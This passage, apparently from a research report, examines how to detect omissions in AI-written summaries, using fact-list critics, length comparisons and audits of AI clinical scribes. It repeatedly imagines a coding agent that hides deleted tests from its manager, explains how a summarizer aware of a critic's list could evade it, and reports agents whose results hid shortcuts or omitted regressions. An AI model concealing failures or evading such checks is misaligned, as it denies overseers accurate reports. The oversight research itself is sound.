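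Another experiment tested whether giving the whole-note critic the pipeline's list would be enough. When the critic had the list in its prompt but still gave one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler pipeline that gave a verdict on each fact reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement, and the separate verdicts for the rest. Similarly, GPT-5.1 without reasoning had been much better at judging words in a list one at a time. Here, the whole-note critic reached only 0.699 even with both the list and extra reasoning.

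The winning prompt from GEPA's first search had used the same approach, instructing the model to list the important facts and then look for each in the note. The researchers first ran it without reasoning, which left the model no room to make the list. It flagged 23.0% of the notes with omissions and almost the same share of the sound ones (21.9%). With reasoning, the model scored nearly all sound notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs. This caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 58.9% of those with critical omissions, while falsely flagging 6.2% of the sound notes.

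Fox and colleagues put the cheaper method's cost at 4.6 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But that covers only one run, and the three runs behind the 36.9% would cost about 14 cents. They also treat the flag as only a score, although the prompt asks the model to list what is missing. If those lists are accurate, the cheaper method's disadvantage would be much smaller.

### What a flag is worth

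If a share $\pi$ of notes have an omission, and a critic has detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 notes have an omission. The table compares the best whole-note critic with the two methods that list facts first.

| Critic | Right flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Omissions missed | Chance that an unflagged note has an omission |
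|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best whole-note critic | 8 | 59 | 12% | 92 | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 25 | 24 | 50% | 75 | 7.9% |
| Prompt found by GEPA | 37 | 56 | 40% | 63 | 7.0% |

Half of the pipeline's flags are worth acting on, but a note that passes still has a 7.9% chance of an omission, down from 10% before the check. A doctor who treats an unflagged note as complete gains almost nothing from the critic and may read the note less carefully.

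The 50% figure is also uncertain, because the pipeline's false-alarm rate comes from three flags on 112 sound notes. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.9% to 7.6%, so between 26% and 75% of the flags could be right.

If critics of software reports had these rates, and the manager waited at every flag, the pipeline would leave her about 174,000 better off per 100 reports, compared with about 126,000 for the other prompt. As in the earlier examples, the other prompt would do better if she could quickly check each flag against the log.

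Physicians also missed most omissions in an experiment that Fox and colleagues cite. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors, so they didn't show the models' particular weakness with missing content. But they reviewed messages, not notes, and didn't have the source document, while the critics had the full transcript. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians who had the source beside them found 50.4% of omissions, which Fox and colleagues consider an optimistic upper bound.

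### Real notes are less complete

The researchers also ran three critics on 261 notes written by the commercial scribes. Reviewing models had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found no error in the other 174. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those with no error found. The prompt found by GEPA flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, and the best whole-note critic flagged 29.9% and 9.8%.

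If 10% of notes had an omission, only about 20% of the pipeline's flags would be correct at these rates. The true share is probably higher, because the 174 notes were not necessarily complete. The pipeline marked an average of two facts as absent from each real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the earlier review missed, and others may be facts that a good note can leave out. The study doesn't show how many there are of each.

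With an adjusted cutoff, the prompt found by GEPA flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. The researchers chose this cutoff using the same notes, so the prompt may do somewhat worse on new ones. A clinic would need a set of its own notes that people had already checked to choose a cutoff. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of them a flag named that same omission, according to a rough comparison of the wording.

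### Objections to the study

The pipeline resembles the procedure that built the benchmark, and the same model listed the facts for both, so the pipeline may be good mainly at finding what that procedure removed. Fox and colleagues reply that a deliberately simple method, with its own prompts and a different model listing the facts, scored 0.801 on the same test pairs, close to the simpler pipeline's 0.786. They also point to the recovery of 646 of 650 facts that people had written down. They cite *Same verdict, different reasons* (2026), in which DeLucia, Huang and colleagues tested critics that judged whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. Those critics did little better than chance, and changing their instructions mostly altered how readily they flagged an answer.

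The simple method is good evidence that listing facts helps in general. DeLucia's results support the claim that ordinary critics fail, but not that a list fixes the problem. None of these replies settles whether the low false-alarm rate is realistic. The researchers had repaired the sound notes to contain the facts on a list much like the pipeline's, so the pipeline was unlikely to flag them. They acknowledge that it would flag real notes more often, as it did with the scribes' notes.

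Composo's commercial interest is another reason for caution, since the authors designed the pipeline themselves. They respond that they have released the benchmark, the prompts and the critics' judgments, and that they included the company's existing critic, which did poorly. Other researchers can rerun the main experiment, but they can't repeat the test on the same commercial notes because the authors withheld the text, citing the scribe companies' terms of service.

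Fox, the lead author, was the physician who checked the results. He reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best whole-note critic disagreed, without knowing which result came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. In a separate test, he graded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's rule. He called only one critical before seeing the model's grades, and six after reading its reasons. He thought all ten mattered to the record. An independent clinician later applied the severity definitions to 12 findings from the companion study, matching the grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three. That supports the definitions, but no outside clinician has checked the critics' flags.

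When a removed fact was still restated elsewhere in the note, both methods usually missed the removal. Of the 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the prompt found by GEPA flagged four. These notes arguably aren't deficient, because they still contain the fact. But Fox and his co-authors reply that in 55 of 61 such cases, counting a few outside the main test, the restatement was under a different heading, so a reader might have to go through the whole note to find it. A doctor who reads everything has the fact, but one who looks only at the medication list may act without it. The researchers suggest checking each section separately. Leaving out these 57 notes would raise detection to only 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the other method.

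Listing facts also makes a critic worse at finding false content, because an invented symptom doesn't remove any listed fact from the note. The pipeline's paired discrimination on added or altered content was 0.661, below all eight whole-note critics, so the pipeline needs a separate check for such errors. According to Fox and colleagues, *CARE* also uses separate detectors for invented and missing content. The prompt found by GEPA avoided this weakness, scoring 0.978, probably because it also has the model check every statement in the note against the transcript.

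### If the summarizer knows the list or writes the record

In these tests the researchers removed the facts themselves, and no summarizer tried to get past the critic. An honest summarizer that knew the critic's list could include every important item, but a dishonest one would learn which facts it could omit without being caught. Suppose a coding agent's log contains ten facts that would each change the manager's decision, and the critic's list has eight of them. An agent that omits one at random will omit a listed fact 80% of the time, which gives the critic a chance to notice. An agent that knows the list can always omit one of the two unlisted facts.

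The agent could also include a listed fact where the manager is unlikely to notice it. The checking prompt in the simpler pipeline counts a fact as present even if it appears in an unexpected section, so an agent could mention the 37 deleted tests in a long paragraph about formatting changes and pass the check. Making the list only after the agent submits its report would help, but a capable agent might predict most of it. Training a summarizer to avoid the critic's flags could have the same effect as showing it the list, because the summarizer would learn which facts the critic looks for.

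The method also depends on who wrote the source record. A consultation transcript records what people said, so an allergy they mentioned is still in the transcript if the scribe leaves it out of the note. If an agent keeps the only notes on its own work, a list of facts made from those notes will lack whatever the agent left out, and the pipeline will pass a report with the same omissions.

False content in the record causes a different problem. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) added synthetic AI-written notes to hospital records that predate language models. The added notes changed the summaries that models later wrote. Unsupported tentative diagnoses passed into those summaries, and standard quality measures did not detect them. A critic that lists facts from such a record could include an unsupported diagnosis and then flag an accurate summary for omitting it.

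## Measurements across summaries of different lengths

Fox and colleagues' method needs a model to read the source record and list its important facts, while a length comparison takes its list from the summaries themselves. If a coding agent reports on one job in 50 words and again in 500, the long report should repeat what the short one says and add to it. If the long report omits a fact from the short one, lack of space can't be the reason. Facts that appear only in the long report are ones the agent drops when space is tight, and the manager may disagree with that choice.

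Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, measured what models keep and drop as the word limit changes. They were studying which information models treat as important, not deception, and they assumed that a model with less room drops the least important information first.

### Breaking summaries into claims

Thirteen models summarized four kinds of text at lengths of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The texts were 200 abstracts of medical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language processing, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts. The abstracts averaged 290 words and the transcripts nearly 11,000. The models ranged from Llama 2, released in 2023, to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results may not hold for models in use in late 2026.

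To compare the summaries, the researchers had GPT-4o read examples at all five lengths and propose questions that most texts of that kind would answer, such as what treatment a trial tested. They grouped equivalent questions, which left 10 to 21 for each kind of text. Llama 3.1 8B then answered each question from the original text and split the answer into single claims. Finally, MiniCheck, a small model, judged whether each summary supported each claim.

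A summary's coverage of a question is the share of the answer's claims that the summary supports. On the medical trials, the average coverage of GPT-4o's summaries rose from 12% at 10 words to 43% at 50 words and 81% at 200.

The claims come from the original text, so the method can detect a detail that every summary leaves out. But the questions come from the summaries, so if every model ignored a whole topic, probably no question would cover it and the omission wouldn't show up in the results.

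### How often facts disappear

Trienes and colleagues call the property that longer summaries keep what shorter ones say incremental consistency. Let $e(a,s_l)$ be 1 if the summary of length $l$ supports claim $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. A claim is consistent if

$$e(a,s_{l_1})\le e(a,s_{l_2})\quad\text{for all } l_1<l_2,$$

which means that once it appears, it stays in every longer version. For each text $d$ and question $t$, let $A_{\text{entailed}}$ be the claims that appear at one length or more, and $A_{\text{consistent}}$ those among them that never disappear. Then

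$$IC=\frac{\sum_{d}\sum_{t}|A_{\text{consistent}}(d,t)|}{\sum_{d}\sum_{t}|A_{\text{entailed}}(d,t)|}.$$

A score of 1 means nothing disappears. The table gives the scores for four of the models and two simple baselines. TextRank is a program that ranks a text's sentences by how strongly they connect to the others. Only some models could read the long transcripts, and the researchers left GPT-4o out of that test to save money.

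| Summarizer | All texts tested | Medical trials | Astrophysics | Language processing | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.68 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 | – |
| TextRank | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

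The 13 models averaged 0.79, so about a fifth of the claims that appeared at some length were missing from a longer version. Newer and larger models did better. GPT-4o leads GPT-4o mini in the first column because its score excludes the meetings. The two were almost level on everything else.

Nobody had asked these models to hide anything, so a manager checking for claims that disappear would get these as false alarms. The trial abstracts yielded about 116 claims each, many of them overlapping. At GPT-4o's rates, six or seven of those claims would disappear from the longer summary, even though the source is only 290 words long. A log of several hours' work would probably produce many more false alarms.

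Some of the disappearances may be measurement errors. MiniCheck judges each claim five times, once per length, and a single mistake in any of three or four of those judgments makes a consistent claim look inconsistent. If it made random mistakes 2% of the time, between 6% and 8% of consistent claims would seem to disappear, about as many as GPT-4o lost on the medical trials. Randomness in the writing also contributes. When the researchers raised the setting that controls it, consistency fell by 1% to 9% for the models that followed length instructions adequately.

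TextRank beat every model because it ranks the sentences and keeps as many from the top as will fit. Its score shows that its ranking is stable, but the ranking could still be poor, since a summarizer that always ranked sentences about deleted tests last would be just as consistent.

### A fact missing from every version

Suppose the manager asks the coding agent for reports of 50, 200 and 500 words on the same job, and a program lists the differences.

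| Fact in the log | 50 words | 200 words | 500 words | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining tests all passed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No difference |
| The agent never ran the stress test | Yes | No | No | Disappears as the report grows |
| The agent replaced the payment library | No | No | Yes | Appears only in the longest report |
| The agent deleted 37 failing tests | No | No | No | No difference |

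When the manager compares the versions, she notices the stress test and the payment library, and she can look up both in the log. She learns nothing about the deleted tests, because no version mentions them.

Incremental consistency also fails to detect facts that every report omits. Three of the four facts appear in at least one report and two of those never disappear, so the score is 2/3. If the agent had kept the stress test in all three reports, it would have scored a perfect 1 while still concealing the deletion. The formula also counts the payment library as consistent, because that fact appears late and then stays. A useful comparison therefore has to list facts that appear late as well as facts that disappear.

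The list of claims that appear only in the longer summaries can get long. GPT-4o's coverage of the medical trials rose from 62% at 100 words to 81% at 200, so at least 22 claims per abstract appeared only in the longest version. A manager who went through that many claims might as well skip the comparison and read the longest report. A critic model could pick out the differences that matter to her decision. This should be easier than finding an omission directly, because the missing fact appears in one of the versions.

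*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) notes that people have trouble comparing summaries of different lengths and may simply prefer the longer one. Its labelers instead judged how good each summary was for its length.

### Which facts models drop

The order in which facts appear as summaries get longer shows which ones a model gives the lowest priority. In 200-word summaries of medical trials, GPT-4o included 92% of the claims about a study's implications and recommendations, but only 69% of those about statistical significance, 68% of those about side effects, and 54% of those about the study's limitations. It left out nearly a third of the claims about side effects even though 200 words is more than two-thirds the length of the average abstract. In the summaries of company filings that Lee and colleagues studied, caveats were also the most likely to be lost.

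Three physicians rated the importance of the same questions from 1 to 5. All three gave the statistical results a 5, while the implications averaged 2. One physician wrote that readers should work out the implications for themselves. Based on their place in GPT-4o's summaries, the statistical results would score 2.5 on the same scale and the implications 4.6.

Eighteen experts gave ratings like these across all four kinds of text. On average, their ratings correlated with what the models included at only 0.24, and Trienes and colleagues conclude that models' priorities match human ones only weakly. The experts also often disagreed with one another. The correlation between experts' ratings was 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for medical trials, 0.26 for language processing and 0.16 for astrophysics. For meetings, Llama 3.1 70B's choices correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.59, about as well as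 the experts matched each other, although this figure is based on only ten questions.

The models also described their own priorities inaccurately. When the researchers asked them to rate the same questions, the ratings correlated with the models' actual choices at 0.33 on average and at 0.56 for the best model, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o's ratings were less consistent from one attempt to the next (a correlation of 0.76) than the priorities visible in its summaries (0.98). To learn what an agent leaves out first, a manager would do better to compare its reports than to ask it.

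### Newer models and what readers highlight

*Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared newer models' judgments of importance with readers' highlights. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 ranked the sentences on 120 web pages by importance. At least 12 people had highlighted passages on each page. Readers highlight early and long sentences more often, so a model could score well by favoring those. The researchers therefore compared each often highlighted sentence with less highlighted ones of similar length and position on the same page.

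When GPT-5.4 kept a fifth of the sentences, it kept 38.4% of the popular ones and 19.9% of comparable others. For comparison, the researchers applied the same limit to one human reader's highlights and scored them against everyone else's. GPT-5.4 did as well as that reader, and Claude Opus 5 scored somewhat higher. This suggests that a current model predicts what a group of readers will highlight about as well as a member of the group does, although GPT-5.4 still dropped more than 60% of the popular sentences.

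The wording of the instruction also mattered. Asking for sentences to be ranked by importance produced results that matched the highlights about twice as well as asking for the sentences a typical reader would highlight.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe acknowledge that their result seems to conflict with the 2025 study and leave the conflict unresolved. Newer models may be better, but the studies also measured different things. The experts rated kinds of information for a summary they imagined writing, while the web readers marked sentences for their own later use. Neither group was making a decision, so neither study shows whether models keep the facts that would change one. The researchers work at Glasp, and all the highlights came from users of one platform.

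### Who should write the versions

A second version of a summary is most informative if its writer chooses facts independently of the first writer. Two runs of the same model are far from independent. Trienes and colleagues had each model write five summaries at every length and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently the runs chose the same claims. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was about 0.80 for medical trials and 0.75 for the other texts.

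If each version includes a share $p$ of the facts and agreement is $\alpha$, the chance that a second version of the same length includes a fact that the first left out is

$$(1-\alpha)\,p.$$

GPT-4o's 50-word summaries covered 43% of the claims about a trial. With an alpha of 0.80, a second 50-word summary would supply about 9% of the claims missing from the first, while one with randomly chosen claims would supply 43%. A 200-word summary by GPT-4o would supply about two-thirds of the missing claims. When claims are omitted for lack of space, a longer summary therefore recovers many more of them than a second short one. This advantage should shrink for longer sources, because 200 words is most of the length of an abstract but a tiny fraction of a long log.

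A different model helps more than a second run of the same model, but it shares many of the first model's priorities. In the highlighting study, the sentences that both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 kept made up 45.5% of those that either kept, compared with 12.1% for random choices. Since each kept a fifth of the page, Claude Opus 5 must have kept only about 9% of the sentences that GPT-5.4 dropped, less than half of the 20% expected if they had chosen independently. If two runs of one model had an alpha of 0.80, the second would keep only about 4% of the sentences that the first dropped. Nakayashiki and Watanabe report that *What Matters to an LLM?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that language models converge on similar priorities, which differ sharply from those of older summarizing programs.

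Trienes and colleagues found that models in the same family did not consistently agree more with each other than with models from other families. Newer and larger models tended to agree more with GPT-4o mini. Choosing another company's best model may therefore add less variety than the manager expects.

Each version should be written from the log in a fresh session, whichever model writes it. An agent that can see its 50-word report while writing the 500-word one may just expand the shorter report and carry over its omissions.

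### Facts found only in the longest version

A claim that appears only in a longer summary may also be false. *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) reports that a factual consistency score fell from 0.486 for 50-token summaries to 0.281 for 150-token ones, while ratings of overall quality rose. The score may depend on length, but a manager should still check such a claim against the log before acting on it.

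*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) provides further evidence that longer answers are less reliable. The researchers gave 16 small open models 3,000 factual questions, first one at a time and then in groups of five within a single request. The models usually did better when the questions were separate. In the grouped requests, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth.

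For nearly all the models, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong in 73% to 78% of cases. In the rest, one was right and the other wrong, although the models had no reason to mislead anyone. These models had at most 12 billion parameters and answered from memory, so a large model reading from a log should contradict itself less often. The study measured whether answers were correct, not whether they left anything out, but it suggests that when two reports disagree about a fact, the manager should ask a separate question about that fact and check the answer.

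Comparing summaries of different lengths may also work less well when the source record is long. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human and model summaries in a collection of science news. People's summaries scored higher for informativeness, by 0.18 points for the shortest third of the sources and 0.54 for the longest third. If models miss more in long sources, more facts may be missing from the summaries at every length, and comparing those summaries can't reveal them.

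### Authors who want to hide a fact

None of these studies tested whether comparing summaries of different lengths reveals something the summarizer was told to conceal, so they give no detection rate for deliberate omissions. There is good reason to expect a low rate, since an agent can leave the deleted tests out of every summary. Separate instances of the same agent can do this without coordinating, because each has the same reason to hide the deletion.

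The comparison would work only if the agent mentioned the deletion by accident. If it did so in 5% of its reports, five independent reports would include at least one mention 23% of the time, and the program would list that mention as a difference. Nobody has shown that concealing agents slip this often, and an agent trained to conceal would presumably slip less.

A fact that appears in a short report but not in a longer one is also weak evidence of bad faith. An agent that meant to hide the skipped stress test is unlikely to have mentioned it in the 50-word report, so random variation or an error by the checking program is more likely. If the manager suspects concealment, she should have a different model write one long report from the commands and results in the log, then compare it with the agent's own long report.

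## What is seen in deployed systems

In ordinary use, unlike in the tests with planted omissions, someone has to find each missing fact, so the measured omission rate depends on who looks and how. Much of the evidence comes from AI scribes, because reviewers can compare the scribe's note with a recording or script of the consultation.

### Omissions in the notes of AI scribes

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial products on scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud and then looked for errors in the draft notes. They found 127 errors in 44 notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Both products averaged about three errors per note, but the one with fewer omissions had more irrelevant or misplaced text.

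Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five products and graded the notes against a list of key facts for each visit. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. The four commercial products left out 13% to 19% of the key facts on average, and a free product left out 34%. The free product's notes were shorter, averaging 271 words compared with 446 to 516 for the others, which may explain part of the difference. Of the 13 errors that could have led to severe harm or death, nine involved omissions. Two products left out a pregnant patient's allergy to aspirin.

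The highest figure, 86.3%, comes from *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024). ChatGPT-4 wrote the notes from transcripts, so the result doesn't describe a product that clinics use.

These three audits are less independent than they seem. Anderson and colleagues took their lists of key facts from the earlier ChatGPT work, and two people worked on both the Anderson study and the residents' study. Grading against a list also probably makes omissions easier to catch than inventions, because a grader who goes down the list notices every missing fact but may pass over an invented one that matches nothing on it. Omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of the errors, but a doctor can't tell from that share how many notes contain one.

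In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe with real patients for two months and reviewed 356 of their own draft notes (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They reported an omission in 18% of the notes, invented information in 11.5%, and material included by mistake in 9.3%. They rated seven of the 64 omissions as potentially serious. Omissions made up 45% of all reported problems, a smaller share than in any of the three audits, although the survey recorded at most one omission per note.

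The physicians counted as an omission anything missing from the note that they would have included themselves, and they typically reviewed the note about four hours after the visit. Biro and colleagues point out that spotting omissions depends on remembering the visit. The physicians may therefore have overlooked some.

The five-product audit also bears on whether a second summary would reveal what the first leaves out. All five products correctly recorded the same 36% of the key facts, and all five got 4% wrong or left them out. For the remaining 60%, at least one product succeeded where another failed, so comparing several products' notes would point to most of the errors. But if the products had failed independently, at their average error rates, all five would have failed on only about 0.1% of the facts, rather than 4%. Either the products share weaknesses or some facts are hard for any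 of them to capture.

### How the reviewer changes the rate

*One note in three* is a census of errors in 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations. Some of the consultations were recordings with actors or simulated visits, and the paper's authors wrote the rest. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, once for each of eleven kinds of error and once for any other kind. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute each of those, and GPT-5.4 decided the cases where they disagreed.

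This panel confirmed 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. That share falls to 24.8% when the count excludes invented names, sexes and dates that access to a patient record might have prevented. Omissions made up only 23.1% of the confirmed errors and appeared in 15.4% of the notes.

The low share of omissions mostly reflects the panel's standard for confirming errors. The panel confirmed 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. A reviewer can confirm or reject a proposed fabrication by searching the transcript, but confirming an omission also requires judging what the note should contain. If the panel had confirmed omissions at the same rate as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class of error.

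The researchers used GPT-5.5 to examine 40 of the rejected omissions and find out why the panel had rejected so many. It classified 17 as unimportant and nine as facts that a note of that kind didn't need. In ten cases the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, and in one the transcript never contained it. It classified the remaining three as wrongly rejected. GPT-5.5 had also been on the panel, so it was partly reviewing its own decisions.

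The researchers then measured the effect of the standard directly by having Claude Opus 5 re-review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, under a different instruction. The strict instruction was to reject an error if there was any defensible reason to do so. The lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error | Omissions among confirmed errors |
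|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5, but changing the instruction had a much larger effect. These figures imply about 0.3 confirmed omissions per note under the panel and 2.5 under the lenient instruction, though removing duplicates would lower the second figure. The residents in the two-product audit found 2.0 per note. Much of the gap between the census and the earlier audits could therefore come from the standard of review, although the products and consultations also differed.

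Nobody knows whether the panel's standard or the clinicians' is right. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also upheld all 13 of the errors they saw that the panel had rated important and then rejected. In total they turned down only one of 46, so either the panel is too strict or clinicians tend to agree with any error they are shown.

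The census also reports that Bergman and colleagues (2026), who work for a scribe company, found errors in 24.4% of the company's notes when an automated reviewer checked them, but in 6.2% of the same notes when clinicians reviewed them without help. NHS England's guidance tells organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but a supplier could truthfully give a very low or a very high figure depending on how the notes were reviewed. To compare two products, a buyer needs the same reviewers to examine both products' notes from the same consultations, using the same instruction.

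Some findings are useful whatever the overall rate. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication lists, and all three products made them. One product repeatedly left out a diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient. One of its notes gave the advice for gastroenteritis without mentioning gastroenteritis. The census has 53 such findings from 22 consultations, across both of the product's note formats. A fixed question such as "Does the note contain the diagnosis I gave the patient?" would catch them. The pattern seems to result from how the product structures its notes, and gives no reason to suspect an intent to mislead.

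### A shortcut that the results didn't show

Reviewers of clinical notes can usually tell what a complete note should contain. With an AI agent, the reader also needs to know how the agent did the work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, conducted for the research institute Data & Society. The team there gives ordinary research tasks to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then examines the results and logs.

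In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used data from a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average, so the results fell within the limits the team had set for a correct answer. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had produced the numbers.

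The agent produced a file of results, and Passi and Singh don't describe a written report. But a sentence giving the two averages would have been close to the truth but misleading, because a biologist would assume they came from all the flies. A critic model that compared the results with the correct answer would have approved them. A biologist could have exposed the shortcut by asking for each fly's average, which the agent hadn't calculated. The log shows what the agent did, but Passi and Singh give no evidence that it intended to mislead anyone.

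In a second case, described by Yang and colleagues, an unsupported claim of a database repair came out when the user questioned it. In a third, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's final report left out four regressions that were in the agent's own earlier records. The final output alone didn't reveal the problem in any of the three cases. Because these are cases that somebody discovered, they can't show how often agents' reports leave out failures or shortcuts, or which method of discovery works best.

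### What people need to connect a result with the work behind it

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can observe what it does, and have real control over it. The fruit fly case depended on the first two, because someone had to know that the laboratory averages each fly separately and see that the agent hadn't done so. A programmer without that knowledge could have read the whole log and found nothing wrong.

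The log can also be impractical to read. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer. In larger jobs, the relevant information may also be spread over plans, records of tool use and the agents' stored notes.

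The lead researcher instead checks a few signals that would look wrong if the analysis had gone wrong. In another task, the agent has to decide when a fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging forward. He plots the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. If they don't, he knows something is wrong before he looks at the agent's conclusions. He can also plot the leg's speed with the cutoff that separates standing from swinging, to see the rule alongside the data it applies to.

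Such a plot is a very short summary of a long analysis, and it can leave out an error too. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible. The agent may not have noticed the shift either, so it could honestly answer a question about errors without mentioning it. To find the shift, a person or program would have to check that the frame numbers in the two files match.

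The number of tests before and after the job would be a similar signal for the manager deciding on a software release. Passi and Singh also recommend that organizations give the people responsible for oversight enough time, training and authority to act on what they find. A manager who sees the test counts but has no authority to delay the release is no better protected than one who never sees them. Passi and Singh describe these needs from fieldwork, but they didn't compare people who had such support with people who didn't.

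### Missing context in answers about the news

Outside medicine and technical work, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, measured missing context in answers to news questions. Journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants produced the answers in May and June 2025, so the rates of missing context may not hold for current versions.

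The journalists found significant problems with context in 14% of the answers. The rate was 23% for Copilot and around 10% for each of the others. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that Copilot did worse because its answers were the shortest. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines a significant problem as one that could materially mislead the user. Such a problem resembles a decision-relevant omission, but the journalists judged which answers could mislead, and nobody measured what readers concluded. The toolkit also counts irrelevant material as a context failure, so some of the 14% may not be omissions.

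When asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. A reader would conclude that climate change had affected about 11% of them. But the researchers had recorded 219 events, had enough information to investigate only 29 in detail, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. ChatGPT's two figures are real, but its answer left out the 29 and was slightly false in saying that all 219 events had been analyzed.

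The journalists who checked the answers reported that a single one could take hours, far longer than most readers will spend.

### Omissions nobody found and checks nobody compared

All these rates leave out the omissions that reviewers missed, and there may be many. If the physicians in the Davis pilot found about half of the omissions, as the clinicians in *CARE* did, and no note had more than one, the true share of notes with an omission would be about 36% instead of 18%. If they found a quarter to a third, as physicians did in the experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, the share would be 54% to 72%. These figures are rough illustrations because the Davis physicians had conducted the visits themselves and were judging a different kind of text. The census has the same gap, because nobody reviewed the 7,780 proposed errors that Claude Opus 5 set aside, and its searches must have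 missed others.

The error rates that users report in surveys depend partly on how carefully they check. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes said they found errors of some kind in 10% to 30% of the documentation. A doctor who checks carefully will report more errors than one who barely looks, even if both use the same product.

Some information is missing from a summary because the source record never captured it. According to *One note in three*, Menz and colleagues (2026) found that scribes with video left out far less from simulated medication histories than scribes with only audio. If a patient holds up a box of pills without naming the drug, the name won't be in an audio transcript, so a critic that compares the note with the transcript can't detect the omission.

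The audits also provide little evidence on whether AI scribes leave out more than doctors do, since most of them didn't examine doctors' own notes of the same visits. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* did compare 18 pairs of notes. The AI notes averaged 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness, which includes freedom from omissions, while the clinicians' notes averaged 3.94. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 compared with 4.67). Eighteen pairs are too few to settle the question, and quality ratings can hide individual omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* recorded deleted words or omissions for all six products it tested, yet rated all their notes good or excellent.

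The audits also don't show how well a doctor's review works as a defense. Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes in the Davis pilot. Physicians left 14.9% of these notes unchanged, and in the typical note they changed 9% of the words. The physicians who rated draft notes found no problem in 68% of them, so many of the unchanged notes may have needed no correction and don't necessarily indicate careless checking. The editing data don't show whether the changes restored missing facts or only altered the style.

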